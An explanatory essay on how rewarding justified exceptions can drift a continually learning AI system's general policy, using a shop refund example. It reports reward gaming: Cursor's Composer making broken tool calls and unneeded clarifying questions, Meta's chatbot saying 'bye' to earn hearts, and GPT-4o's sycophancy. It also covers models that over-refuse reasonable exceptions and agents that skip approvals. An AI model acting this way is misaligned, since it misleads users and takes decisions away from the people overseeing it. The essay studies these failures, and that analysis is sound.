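# How individually granted exceptions can shift the general policy of a continually learning AI system

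## When do many exceptions amount to a change of policy?

A continually learning AI system keeps changing after its release, either because its developers train it on users' reactions or because they give it a memory that it consults and adds to. Most of what it learns this way is useful or at least harmless. But when the system bends a rule for someone with a good reason and that person responds warmly, the response makes similar behaviour more likely, possibly even towards people without a good reason. After enough repetitions, the system may treat everyone differently, though nobody decided that it should.

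### Policy, reward and feedback

These systems are mostly large language models, programs that write text one fragment at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Each pick involves chance, so a model can answer the same message differently on two occasions. The model's weights, a very large set of numbers, determine the odds, and training adjusts the weights.

A model's *policy* is how it responds across all the cases it may meet, including cases that never came up in its training. The word comes from reinforcement learning, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains as learning that aims at higher rewards, where a reward is a number that scores what the system did. In symbols, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to conversation x, and the policy is π as a whole. The written "policies" of shops and airlines are better called rules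 here, because a model's policy is not a text that anyone can read.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, on a smaller body of material, to adjust its behaviour. One widespread form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces it to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained game-playing and robotic agents on people's preferences between pairs, and gives the recipe for language models in three steps. Developers first train the model to imitate good replies that people have written. Then they ask people which of two replies is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the answers. The usual assumption is

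P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Last, the developers adjust the policy so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the model of the first step. (The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are equal.) The effect, in the account of *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to raise the probability of preferred answers and lower that of the others.

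In the simplest version of RLHF, the developer collects all the comparisons from annotators beforehand. In continual learning, users take the annotators' place, and the deployment feedback consists of their ratings, their follow-up messages and the work they keep or throw away. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding model that learns this way, with a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) reaching users as often as every five hours. Other systems store notes instead of changing the weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents of this kind that learn only from feedback arriving after each task. The weakest grade of that feedback corresponds to a customer confirming that the problem is solved.

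A confirmation such as a five-star rating gives very little information about how widely a change should apply. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that a single user message can support several changes, some of which should apply more widely than others. They sort the parts of each message by whether the change is needed in every valid answer to the task, suits only some conditions, or teaches nothing reliable about the task. A written complaint can sometimes be sorted this way, but a five-star rating cannot, because it doesn't show which part of the reply earned it or for whom the same reply would be wrong.

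### One late refund

For example, an online shop might require its assistant to refuse refunds more than 30 days after purchase. A customer asks for a refund on day 33, explaining that they spent most of the month in hospital and could not send the goods back. The assistant would refuse on most runs, but this time it grants the refund, and the customer gives it five stars. If everyone at the shop thinks the refund was right, it is an *exception*, which is a departure from a general rule, justified by some feature of the particular case. A different customer also asks for a refund on day 33, just as politely, but gives no reason for being late. This is the *near-miss case*, which resembles the exception but lacks the feature that justified it.

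After some months and many updates, the shop notices that its assistant grants more late refunds than it used to. This increase could have four different causes. The model may have learned only the hospital exception, so it now refunds patients it used to turn away. It may have become more lenient with late requests of every kind. It may have forgotten the rule through unrelated training, such as fine-tuning on product descriptions. Or the model may not have changed, and more of the customers writing in have been ill. Only the second cause, general leniency, could be policy drift, and only if it lasts, has built up over many updates, and nobody chose it.

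The shop can tell these histories apart by putting the same few messages to the old checkpoint and the new one, many times each.

| What happened | Hospital, day 33 | No reason, day 33 | No reason, day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model learned only the hospital exception | pays more often | refuses, as before | pays, as before |
| Model became laxer with late requests | pays more often | pays more often | pays, as before |
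| Model forgot the rule | erratic | erratic | may refuse |
| Mix of customers changed | as before | as before | as before |

The hospital message reveals little, because a model that learned the exception and a model that stopped applying the deadline would both grant the refund. The near-miss message is the main way to tell them apart. If only the mix of customers has changed, the checkpoints will respond to the test messages in the same way, however steeply the refund bill has risen.

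Forgetting is harder to separate from laxity. A model that has only become more generous should still pay a refund on day 20 and state the deadline correctly when asked, whereas a model that has forgotten the rule may get both wrong. But forgetting could also happen to make a model more generous, so a cleaner check is to repeat the training without the ratings of refunds granted as exceptions. If the customer with no reason still gets paid, those ratings were not responsible. Sometimes the rule is part of the assistant's instructions. The airline test in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), for instance, gives the agent the airline's whole policy as its system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. A model with the refund rule in its prompt can stop following the 30-day deadline but can't lose access to it.

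The number of exceptions therefore doesn't show whether the policy has changed. A shop could pay ten thousand hospital patients on day 33 without changing how its assistant treats other late customers. It could also find, after paying only three, that the assistant's answer to the near-miss customer has changed, although telling whether the change is larger than chance would produce takes numerical measures and many repetitions.

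*MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents with a stored memory, includes a scenario very close to the refund example, in which an agent remembers full refunds for lost packages and extends them to customers who signed for their goods. In another, an agent turns past refunds of small amounts into a general rule for saving costs, even where that invites abuse. In a third, the agent becomes too strict. After reading on a forum that customers who return a lot are always cheating, it adopts a rule of declining refund-only requests from any account with a return rate above 15%. These scenarios were written to probe for a weakness, and they concern memory, where the retrieved note can be read directly. They make the refund example look realistic, but they don't show how often ratings on justified exceptions have the same effect on a model's weights.

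### An exception to what?

Whether the hospital refund is an exception, as assumed so far, depends on how the shop worded its rule. Had the rule been "no refunds after 30 days, unless the customer was in hospital", the assistant would have given the same person the same refund without making an exception.

The airline policy in *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, lets economy passengers cancel after the first 24 hours only if they bought travel insurance "and the condition is met", or if the airline cancelled the flight. In the version that *τ-Emotion-Bench* reproduces, the insurance costs 30 dollars and covers health and weather. An agent that refunds a sick passenger with insurance is applying the rule, while refunding one without insurance is making an exception, perhaps a humane one. Sometimes the policy's wording doesn't settle whether an action is an exception. *Policy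 Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) quotes one clause that forbids any modification of basic economy flights and another that allows all reservations, including basic economy, to change cabin. A change of cabin might break the first clause, or the second clause might show that "modification" never included cabin changes.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer drew a general conclusion from cases like these in "Exceptions", an article in the University of Chicago Law Review (1991). Schauer argued that whether a qualification appears as an exception or as part of the rule itself depends largely on which words the language happens to have. If there is a word for the narrower category, the rule can use it and needs no "unless". Schauer therefore saw "no difference between adding an exception to a rule and simply changing it". A decision-maker who adds an "unless" while deciding a case, rather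 than applying one already in the rule, has made a new rule.

Taken literally, this claim means that the first hospital refund already changed the shop's rule, so the number of later exceptions would not matter. Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, argues that Schauer had only one sort of case in mind, where following a rule would defeat the rule's own purpose. In such a case, departing from the rule does amount to admitting that it was badly drafted. In other cases the rule is fine and something else outweighs it. A doctor who runs through a door marked "authorized personnel" because someone inside is having a heart attack has not changed the rule about who may enter. For Finkelstein, a true exception comes from a competing rule or principle and leaves the original rule intact.

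The hospital refund could be either sort of case, depending on the purpose of the 30-day limit. If the limit exists to give customers a fair chance to inspect the goods, a patient who spent those days in hospital never had that chance. The rule failed to serve its purpose, and the sensible repair is to rewrite it so that days in hospital don't count. If the limit exists so that the shop can close its books, a refund on day 33 disturbs the books equally whoever asks for it. A shop that pays anyway does so out of compassion, which overrides the rule in this case without changing it.

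The dispute between Schauer and Finkelstein does not affect the central test, because the customer with no reason gets no refund on either reading. It does matter for cases in between, such as a customer whose parcel sat in a depot for two weeks. On the first reading, that customer should probably get a refund because they lost inspection time, but on the second they have no great claim to compassion. A model cannot learn from the rating on the hospital refund which reading was right. Near-miss cases that lack every plausible justification are therefore better tests for drift than cases on which the shop's own staff would disagree.

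Schauer returned to the subject in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, where he reviewed Luis Duarte d'Almeida's *Allowing for Exceptions* and found its answer more than plausible. The answer depends on who has the burden of proof. Whoever enforces a rule has to show that it applies, while whoever claims an exception has to show that the exception applies. At the refund desk, the shop only needs to show the date of purchase, and the customer has to bring up the hospital stay. An assistant that begins to ask every late customer whether they might have been ill relieves them of part of that burden. This also loosens the policy, in a way that comparing wordings would not reveal.

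The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that no list of a rule's exceptions can be complete, and Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* develops a logic in which rules still bind even without a complete list. If Hart was right, some justified refunds will always fall outside the text of the shop's policy. The number of departures from the text is therefore a poor measure of drift. It can rise because the assistant handles unforeseen cases well, and it can fall because someone redrafts the policy. Comparing how each checkpoint handles the same set of cases avoids both problems.

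### Better, and chosen by whom?

Even if the near-miss answers really have shifted, the change need not be bad. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes rules as generalisations that inevitably give the wrong result in some cases. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and allows some reckless adults to drive. The 30-day limit must also give the wrong result in some cases, so a model that applies it less rigidly may be correcting a fault.

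Language models have tended to be too rigid about rules, at least by the standard of ordinary opinion. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compared the responses of 303 people in the United States and thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 to ten scenarios, each with six degrees of rule-breaking. In one scenario, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer's shirt arrived torn. Most people (72.7%) would process the return, but the models mostly refused. In another, 79.1% of people approved a welfare benefit for a family one dollar over the income limit. People also considered the size of the breach, as 90.6% refused a delivery 15 miles outside the permitted radius, but 59.6% accepted one a hundredth of a mile outside. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all sixty combinations of scenario and degree, and Google's,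 the most flexible, did so in all but twelve.

This evidence concerns exceptions directly, but it comes from models as their developers released them and doesn't show how rewarding one exception affects the next decision. It does show that strict refusal is a doubtful standard for judging an assistant, particularly in cases close to the cutoff. If an assistant starts to refund customers who are an hour late with no excuse, it may have moved closer to what most people would do. DiSorbo and colleagues add that rigidity may still be preferable where an exception has serious legal consequences or affects many people beyond the one asking. A refund rule that thousands of customers can test is arguably such a case.

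Whether a looser rule is better is a separate question from whether someone with the authority to loosen it did so. Schauer distinguishes the power to apply a rule from the power to revise it, using the example of a police officer who may conduct electronic surveillance without a court order only in listed emergencies. The officer meets an unlisted case where surveillance would plainly do good. Schauer is reluctant to let the officer go ahead, even granting that the officer may be right. Officers make mistakes about when they are right, and a procedure that produces six errors in a thousand decisions is better than one that produces ten, even if each of the six looks foolish on its own. Whoever designs the arrangement as a whole should therefore decide who may revise the rule.

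Businesses also limit what their assistants can grant without approval. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a support agent may offer a small goodwill credit, but anything larger needs approval from the finance department. The customer demands far more and no approval exists, so a reply that promises the money is wrong, however reasonable the demand. In another task, the ticket contains a planted comment in which the customer claims that a member of staff has already agreed to a full refund. That claim does not authorize a refund, and a five-star rating is even weaker grounds for one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats human feedback as noisy, partial evidence of what people value. In the refund case, the people giving the feedback also receive the money, so even a late customer with no excuse has good reason to rate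 a refund highly.

Someone other than the assistant should decide which customer expectations justify changing a policy. *PolicyBank* (2026), which deals with agents that refine their understanding of written policies, counts "overly restrictive" wording among the gaps to look for. Its example is travel insurance that covers cancellation only for specific reasons when customers legitimately expect more. This is a fair observation, but if the assistant decided for itself which expectations are legitimate, the same reasoning would justify a refund for anyone disappointed by the 30-day limit.

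For the refund rule, only the shop can make the looser rule its policy. Customers did not choose that rule by being pleased, and the engineers did not choose it by deciding to train on ratings, even though it resulted from that training. The shop would have to see how the new checkpoint treats late customers who give no reason, understand that this differs from before, and accept it. It could accept the change after the fact, and the looser rule would then be its policy, whether or not it was wise. Failing to object is not enough, especially when a new version can arrive every five hours and nobody has looked at the near-miss cases since the last one.

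## How do deployed models learn from their users, and what has gone wrong?

Few AI systems that learn by reward keep learning after release. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the usual practice "train-then-fix": developers train a system, freeze it, and retrain it only when its performance drops. They think this is wasteful when users keep reacting to the system, and cite two exceptions. These are the code editor Cursor and the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers with riders using a system that updates itself from the outcomes of earlier matches.

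Cursor, Meta and OpenAI have each published an account of training on users' reactions and what went wrong. None of them recorded which rewarded replies were justified exceptions to a rule, so their experience is only analogous to the refund example.

An earlier experiment, Suhr and Artzi's *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2023), shows the basic loop on a small scale. People played a card-collecting game with an agent, typing instructions and pressing a positive or negative button as it moved. After each round, the researchers retrained the agent on all the feedback so far and put the new version into the game. Over eleven rounds, its accuracy in following instructions rose by 15.4 percentage points, and players adapting to the agent could not account for the improvement. Only 63.1% of its actions received feedback, although the players knew that their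 feedback would train the agent. The researchers copied rewards back to unrated actions up to eight steps earlier, which raised the share of actions with a reward to 82.2%. About 7% of the rewards were wrong. The players shared a score with the agent, so a bad move hurt them too, and they had good reason to rate it negatively.

### From one edit to a new checkpoint

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a feature that guesses a programmer's next change and displays it for the programmer to accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

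0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will therefore show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that, although nobody has given it a rule about when to make suggestions. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would lower the threshold to 10%, and users everywhere would see more suggestions.

The weights change by a method known as the policy gradient. For a suggestion a, shown in situation s, training moves the weights in the direction

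R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s),

where R is the reward and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that most quickly makes the same suggestion more likely in the same situation. A positive reward makes the suggestion more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The calculation is only correct for suggestions that the current model produced, so Cursor had to release each new version before it could collect data for the next. For Tab, one cycle took one and a half to two hours, with over 400 million requests a day to learn from. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. A great many separate reactions had changed a general habit, as the developers intended.

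Composer does more than Tab. It edits code on instruction, reads files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described its training in March 2026. (SpaceX acquired Cursor that August and has since renamed it Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).)

Suppose a programmer asks Composer to fix a bug in how a program handles dates, and Composer rewrites a function. The editor records the programmer's reaction, which usually comes within an hour. Cursor's servers combine it with other interactions, totalling billions of tokens (fragments of text), and convert them into rewards. The reward is presumably higher if the programmer keeps the function and lower if they send an annoyed follow-up message. The training system then uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights. Before releasing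 the new checkpoint, Cursor runs tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that the model hasn't become significantly worse. If it passes, users get it, and the next round uses their reactions to it. Each round takes about five hours.

The date-bug edit has almost no influence on its own. Jackson and colleagues call the training objective noisy and report needing large batches to see progress. By the same reasoning, one five-star rating for a hospital refund would probably have no effect that a shop could notice. It would matter as part of a batch in which many other ratings favored the same behavior.

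Cursor checked the results with A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The gains look modest beside Tab's, though each is an average over all kinds of work. Such an average can improve while the model gets worse at something rare, and requests for exceptions are rare in most businesses.

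### Broken calls and unnecessary questions

Composer's training went wrong in at least two ways. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so these calls never earned a negative reward. Composer began to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail.

The model couldn't have learned this from the broken calls themselves, because they were left out of training. A plausible explanation is that it learned from its failed attempts, which earned negative rewards and became less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, the probability those attempts lost went to the alternatives, including the broken call. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

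The second failure is closer to the refund example. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and code it didn't write could not lower its score, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, since a programmer who asks for "the old format" may mean any of three formats, but the reward also favored questions when the request was clear.

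A hypothetical example shows why. If a good edit gets a reward of 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, an edit with a chance p of being good gets 2p − 1 on average. Asking is then better whenever p is below one half, whether or not the request is ambiguous. A clear but difficult request can be risky to edit, like an ambiguous one, but it has no ambiguity to justify a question. Jackson and colleagues write that the incentive "never reverses", meaning that the reward would keep favoring questions however rare edits became. The share of responses with edits was falling steeply when the team noticed it in monitoring and changed the reward.

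Composer's unnecessary questions came from a flaw in how Cursor calculated the reward, whereas the refund problem could arise without such a flaw, because customers like getting refunds. Cursor also tracked how often Composer made edits but did not report separate figures for clear and ambiguous requests. The case therefore shows a behaviour that is right in some situations becoming too general under training on deployment feedback, but not that rewarding the justified questions caused the unjustified ones.

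Jackson and colleagues are fairly relaxed about such failures. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each attempt to exploit the reward becomes in effect a bug report. This is reasonable for programmers, because someone who wanted a bug fixed and got a pointless question has lost time and will probably show it. But the argument depends on the person who reacts also being the person harmed by the failure. When a model grants a refund by mistake, the shop loses the money, and the customer who received it is unlikely to report the error.

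Longer tasks make it harder to tell which of the model's actions a user is reacting to. When Cursor introduced Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it noted that a single run can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes it increasingly hard to work out which part led to the reward. If an agent skips a required approval during a three-hour job and the user likes the result, training may reinforce skipping the approval.

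### Hearts and complaints

Meta trained on a much sparser signal. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, the "Love" reaction, and about 0.1% of replies receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts correlated more strongly with users returning in their second week. They trained a reward model on a million examples, with the proportion of replies that had hearts raised to 10%, to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart.

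To check the reward model, the researchers had it score replies from ten successive chatbot versions to the same 10,000 prompts. They then compared each version's average score with the change in how often real users gave its replies a heart. The correlation was strong, at 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. But none of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the result doesn't show that the scores stay reliable once a model is trained to raise them. Hearts also may not reflect the quality of the replies.

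Three versions of the chatbot were then trained with the same reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), differing only in the weight on predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" | Safety violations in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% | 12.7% |

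The 28% increase was small in absolute terms. The share of replies with a heart rose from 0.1% to 0.128%, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%. Both versions trained on hearts also became more cheerful in tone and asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of a reply.

The goodbyes arose because people tend to leave a heart when they finish a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. A warm farewell is a good reply to someone who is leaving, but after training the chatbot also said goodbye to people who weren't. Han and colleagues quote a reply to a user's greeting that says it was "nice chatting with you" and wishes the user a wonderful day. The most heavily trained version answered gibberish with "Bye!" turn after turn. As with Composer's questions, the model repeated a rewarded behaviour outside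 the circumstances that had made it appropriate. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high, which should permit "bye" at the end of a conversation and discourage it elsewhere.

The team also observed a problem closer to granted exceptions. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users rarely react warmly to any refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only marginally, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Safety violations still rose by a little over one percentage point in both heart-trained versions. Meta's safety reward would not protect a shop's refund policy, because it penalises harmful content, and a polite message granting a late refund contains none.

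Ratings are not the only deployment feedback. Users often write back to correct a reply or complain about it, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, used these complaints for training. (The name is an acronym and has nothing to do with policy drift.) They started from real conversations with ChatGPT, in which GPT-4 had labelled each user turn as satisfied, dissatisfied or neither. The reply that led to a complaint, y⁻, becomes the one to avoid. The model being trained then writes a new reply, y⁺, with the complaint in view and an instruction to do better, and this becomes the one to prefer. Training minimises

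−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ),

where π_ref is a reference model, a fixed earlier version, and β sets how strongly to weigh departures from it. The loss falls as the new reply becomes more likely, and the old one less likely, than they were under the reference model. On WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests, the scores of two models rose by up to 6.2% and 7.6% over the untrained versions.

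The method assumes that the user's complaint is fair, as complaints about faulty code often are. In the case of the customer who was refused on day 33, gave no reason for being late, and wrote back angrily, the correct refusal would become y⁻. The model would write y⁺ with the angry message as part of its input, and no step checks whether y⁺ follows the shop's rule. If y⁺ granted the refund, training would reward an unjustified refund that no one had granted in a real conversation. Wang and colleagues did not test such requests, so how often a model would grant them is unknown. The labels can also be wrong, because a classifier may misinterpret what a user meant.

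*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* presents a similar method, which rewrites unsatisfactory replies using what the user said next. In its second method, the reward depends on a profile of the user drawn from their past conversations. This could help confine a preference to the person who holds it. But an exception is granted because of a circumstance, so the system should refuse the hospital patient who returns next year with another late parcel and no excuse.

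### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure in training on user feedback is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

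OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals at once, and that their relative weights shape the result. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

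Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that flattery lowers a reply's score on the main signal by 0.3 points. If a new approval signal adds 0.2 points for flattery, flattery still lowers the total score by 0.1. If a different change instead halves the influence of the main signal, flattery lowers the score by 0.15. With both changes, flattery gains 0.2 points and loses 0.15, so it raises the score by 0.05. Someone who tested each change separately would have approved both, because neither makes flattery raise the score on its own.

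OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it. The results of its fixed tests generally looked fine, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, users who tried the new model seemed to like it, which was to be expected because the update had made the model better at pleasing them. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

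OpenAI's account describes a shift in reward signals, not an exception granted to one user with a good reason that the model then extended to everyone. The change arrived in one update and lasted only a few days, so it was not policy drift in the full sense either. But the tests could fail in the refund example too. A shop that judged new checkpoints by customer ratings could approve a laxer refund policy for much the same reason that OpenAI approved a more flattering model.

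OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. By August 2025 it had also changed its training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal to discourage flattery. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early measurements of real traffic, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The traffic figures are probably better evidence, because training had directly rewarded low scores of the kind measured on the test messages.

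OpenAI continued to learn from users with GPT-5, which included a router, a component that decides which model should answer a message. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and created new test sets for the release. These measures address sycophancy and emotional distress, which OpenAI knew to look for. A business with its own rule about refunds would have to write its own tests for it.

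### Who leaves feedback

Even when a reward is calculated accurately, it reflects only the users who give feedback. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, often because they feel strongly. In the conversations they studied, 12% contained a dissatisfied message and 5% a satisfied one. Meta's hearts came disproportionately from people using the chatbot for companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Training on those hearts increased the rate of hearts most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The loss of helpfulness appeared in a score based on paid annotators' judgments, but would not have appeared in a count of hearts.

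At the refund desk, the imbalance would favour looser rules. Imagine 1,000 customers ask for late refunds, 100 because they were in hospital and 900 for no particular reason. The assistant refunds most of the first group and a tenth of the second. Suppose a fifth of the customers who get refunds leave five stars, and a tenth of those refused leave one star.

| Late customers | Number | Ratings they leave |
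|---|---|---|
| Hospital, paid | 80 | 16 five-star |
| Hospital, refused | 20 | 2 one-star |
| No reason, paid | 90 | 18 five-star |
| No reason, refused | 810 | 81 one-star |

Every rating in the table favors paying refunds, even though more than half of the five-star ratings were for unjustified refunds and 81 of the 83 one-star ratings were for correct refusals.

The usual remedy for uneven response rates, giving more weight to the groups that respond less, would make matters worse here. Refused customers respond half as often as customers who got refunds, so the shop would count each of their ratings twice, which would double the complaints about correct refusals. Persuading every customer to leave a rating wouldn't help either. The 90 unjustified refunds hurt the shop and the customers who eventually pay higher prices, and weighting can't recover their opinions because they took no part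 in the conversations and left no ratings.

Signals that nobody has to volunteer are better in this respect. One such signal is whether an edit stays in the code, which a colleague can affect by deleting a bad edit even if they have never used Composer. But Cursor usually had its feedback within an hour, and a colleague may not open the file until the following week. A shop's accounts also record what each refund cost, but usually long after the customer's five-star rating has been used in training, and they don't show which refunds were mistakes.

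The customers who write in are also an unrepresentative sample, even before they start adapting their requests to what the assistant grants. Some late customers read the 30-day rule, accepted it and kept the goods. A looser policy is unfair to them because it benefits only those who ask, and ratings won't capture that unfairness because these customers never contacted the assistant.

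## Why would rewarding one exception change other cases?

A language model answers every message using the same weights, so changing the weights for one message changes them for the others too. A refund assistant could avoid this spillover by storing a separate probability of granting a refund for every possible message. A five-star rating on the hospital refund would then change only one entry, but the assistant would be useless because almost every message it received would be new. Shared weights are what allow a language model to answer new messages, so spillover is part of how the model normally works. The process that extends the hospital exception to the next patient may also extend it to someone who was never ill.

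### One training step, two cases

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how much a training step on one case changes a model's answer to another. Suppose the step is on conversation x, with y as the answer to encourage. For a different conversation x′, the log-probabilities of the possible answers change by about

−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives the full derivation. The step moves the weights by −η times the gradient of the loss on x. A small move in the weights changes the log-probabilities on x′ by roughly their own gradient times that move. Multiplying the two, and separating what belongs to x from what belongs to x′, leaves three factors and an error that shrinks with η².

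G is the gap between the model's current answer to x and the answer that training encourages. If the model grants the hospital refund 5% of the time, the gap is 0.95, and at 99% it is only 0.01. (In the formula G is negative for the encouraged answer, and the minus sign in front turns it into an increase.)

A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A, which depends only on x′, translates a change in the scores into a change in log-probabilities. It is small for an answer that is already almost certain.

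K, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how much the two cases depend on the same weights. Each case has a list of how strongly every weight affects the scores, and K is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It is large if the same weights matter to both cases in the same direction, and zero if the cases have no weights in common. G does not depend on which other case is considered, and A does not depend on what the model was trained on. So if a rating on the hospital refund affects the late customer with no reason more than it affects a customer asking about shoe sizes, the difference is mostly due to K.

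Ren illustrates this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. After one training step on a picture of a 4, the network was also more likely to read a 9 as a 4, while its reading of a 0 hardly changed. A 4 and a 9 look alike to people, and they are also similar in K. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the same effect may explain some false statements by fine-tuned language models, in which the model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another.

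Training on rewards works similarly. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) extends the formula to replies that the model writes itself, with the reward multiplying each reply's contribution. Tomihari also splits K into two parts. One measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two texts are, and the other depends on how those representations respond to training. In two models of about three billion weights, representations of different texts were already quite similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one and 0.66 in the other, where 1 means pointing in the same direction.

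As long as two representations point in broadly the same direction, the first part of K raises the rewarded word more than any other word, whatever the context. Rewarding "approved" in reply to the hospital patient would therefore favour "approved" in replies to other people. Only the second part allows finer distinctions between contexts. Tomihari used this to explain why models become more repetitive under reward training and did not study exceptions to rules, but the calculation applies to any rewarded reply.

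### A refund assistant with two weights

A model small enough to work through by hand shows how far the spillover can go. Let the assistant grant a late refund with probability

P(grant) = σ(w_late + h · w_hosp),

where h is 1 if the customer was in hospital and 0 otherwise. Every late request uses the weight w_late, which starts at −3. Only hospital cases use w_hosp, which starts at 0. Since σ(−3) is about 0.05, the assistant begins by granting 5% of both kinds of request.

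Suppose we now train it only on hospital refunds that it granted and that earned five stars. Each refund raises both weights by η(1 − p), where p is the current chance of granting a hospital refund. The increases are equal because both weights contributed to the score in the same way. In the formula, K is 2 between two hospital cases, which share two weights, and 1 between a hospital case and a late request with no reason, which share one. The score for the no-reason request therefore rises half as fast as the hospital score.

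| w_late | w_hosp | Hospital refunds granted | No-reason refunds granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 18% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 99% | 69% |

By the time the assistant has properly learned the hospital exception, it also pays half of the late customers who give no reason, although nobody rewarded such a payment. A customer who writes on day 20 is unaffected, because that request is on time and doesn't use w_late.

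Rewarding a second kind of exception makes the problem worse. Suppose the shop next rewards refunds to bereaved customers, whose own weight starts at 0. Because w_late is now 0, the assistant already grants half of these requests. Training it to grant 95% of them adds 1.5 to both weights, and the assistant then refunds customers with no reason 82% of the time.

### What a thumbs-up leaves open

The ratings alone don't explain why the two-weight assistant ends up paying 50% of late customers who give no reason. After training, the hospital score is 3, and any pair of weights that adds up to 3 would fit the rewarded cases equally well. With w_late at −3 and w_hosp at 6, the assistant would have learned the exception exactly and would still pay only 5% of late customers with no reason. With w_late at 3 and w_hosp at 0, it would have learned that late customers get refunds, and it would pay 95%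 of them. The five-star ratings can't show whether the reason or the request earned the reward, because every rewarded customer had been in hospital and had also asked for a late refund.

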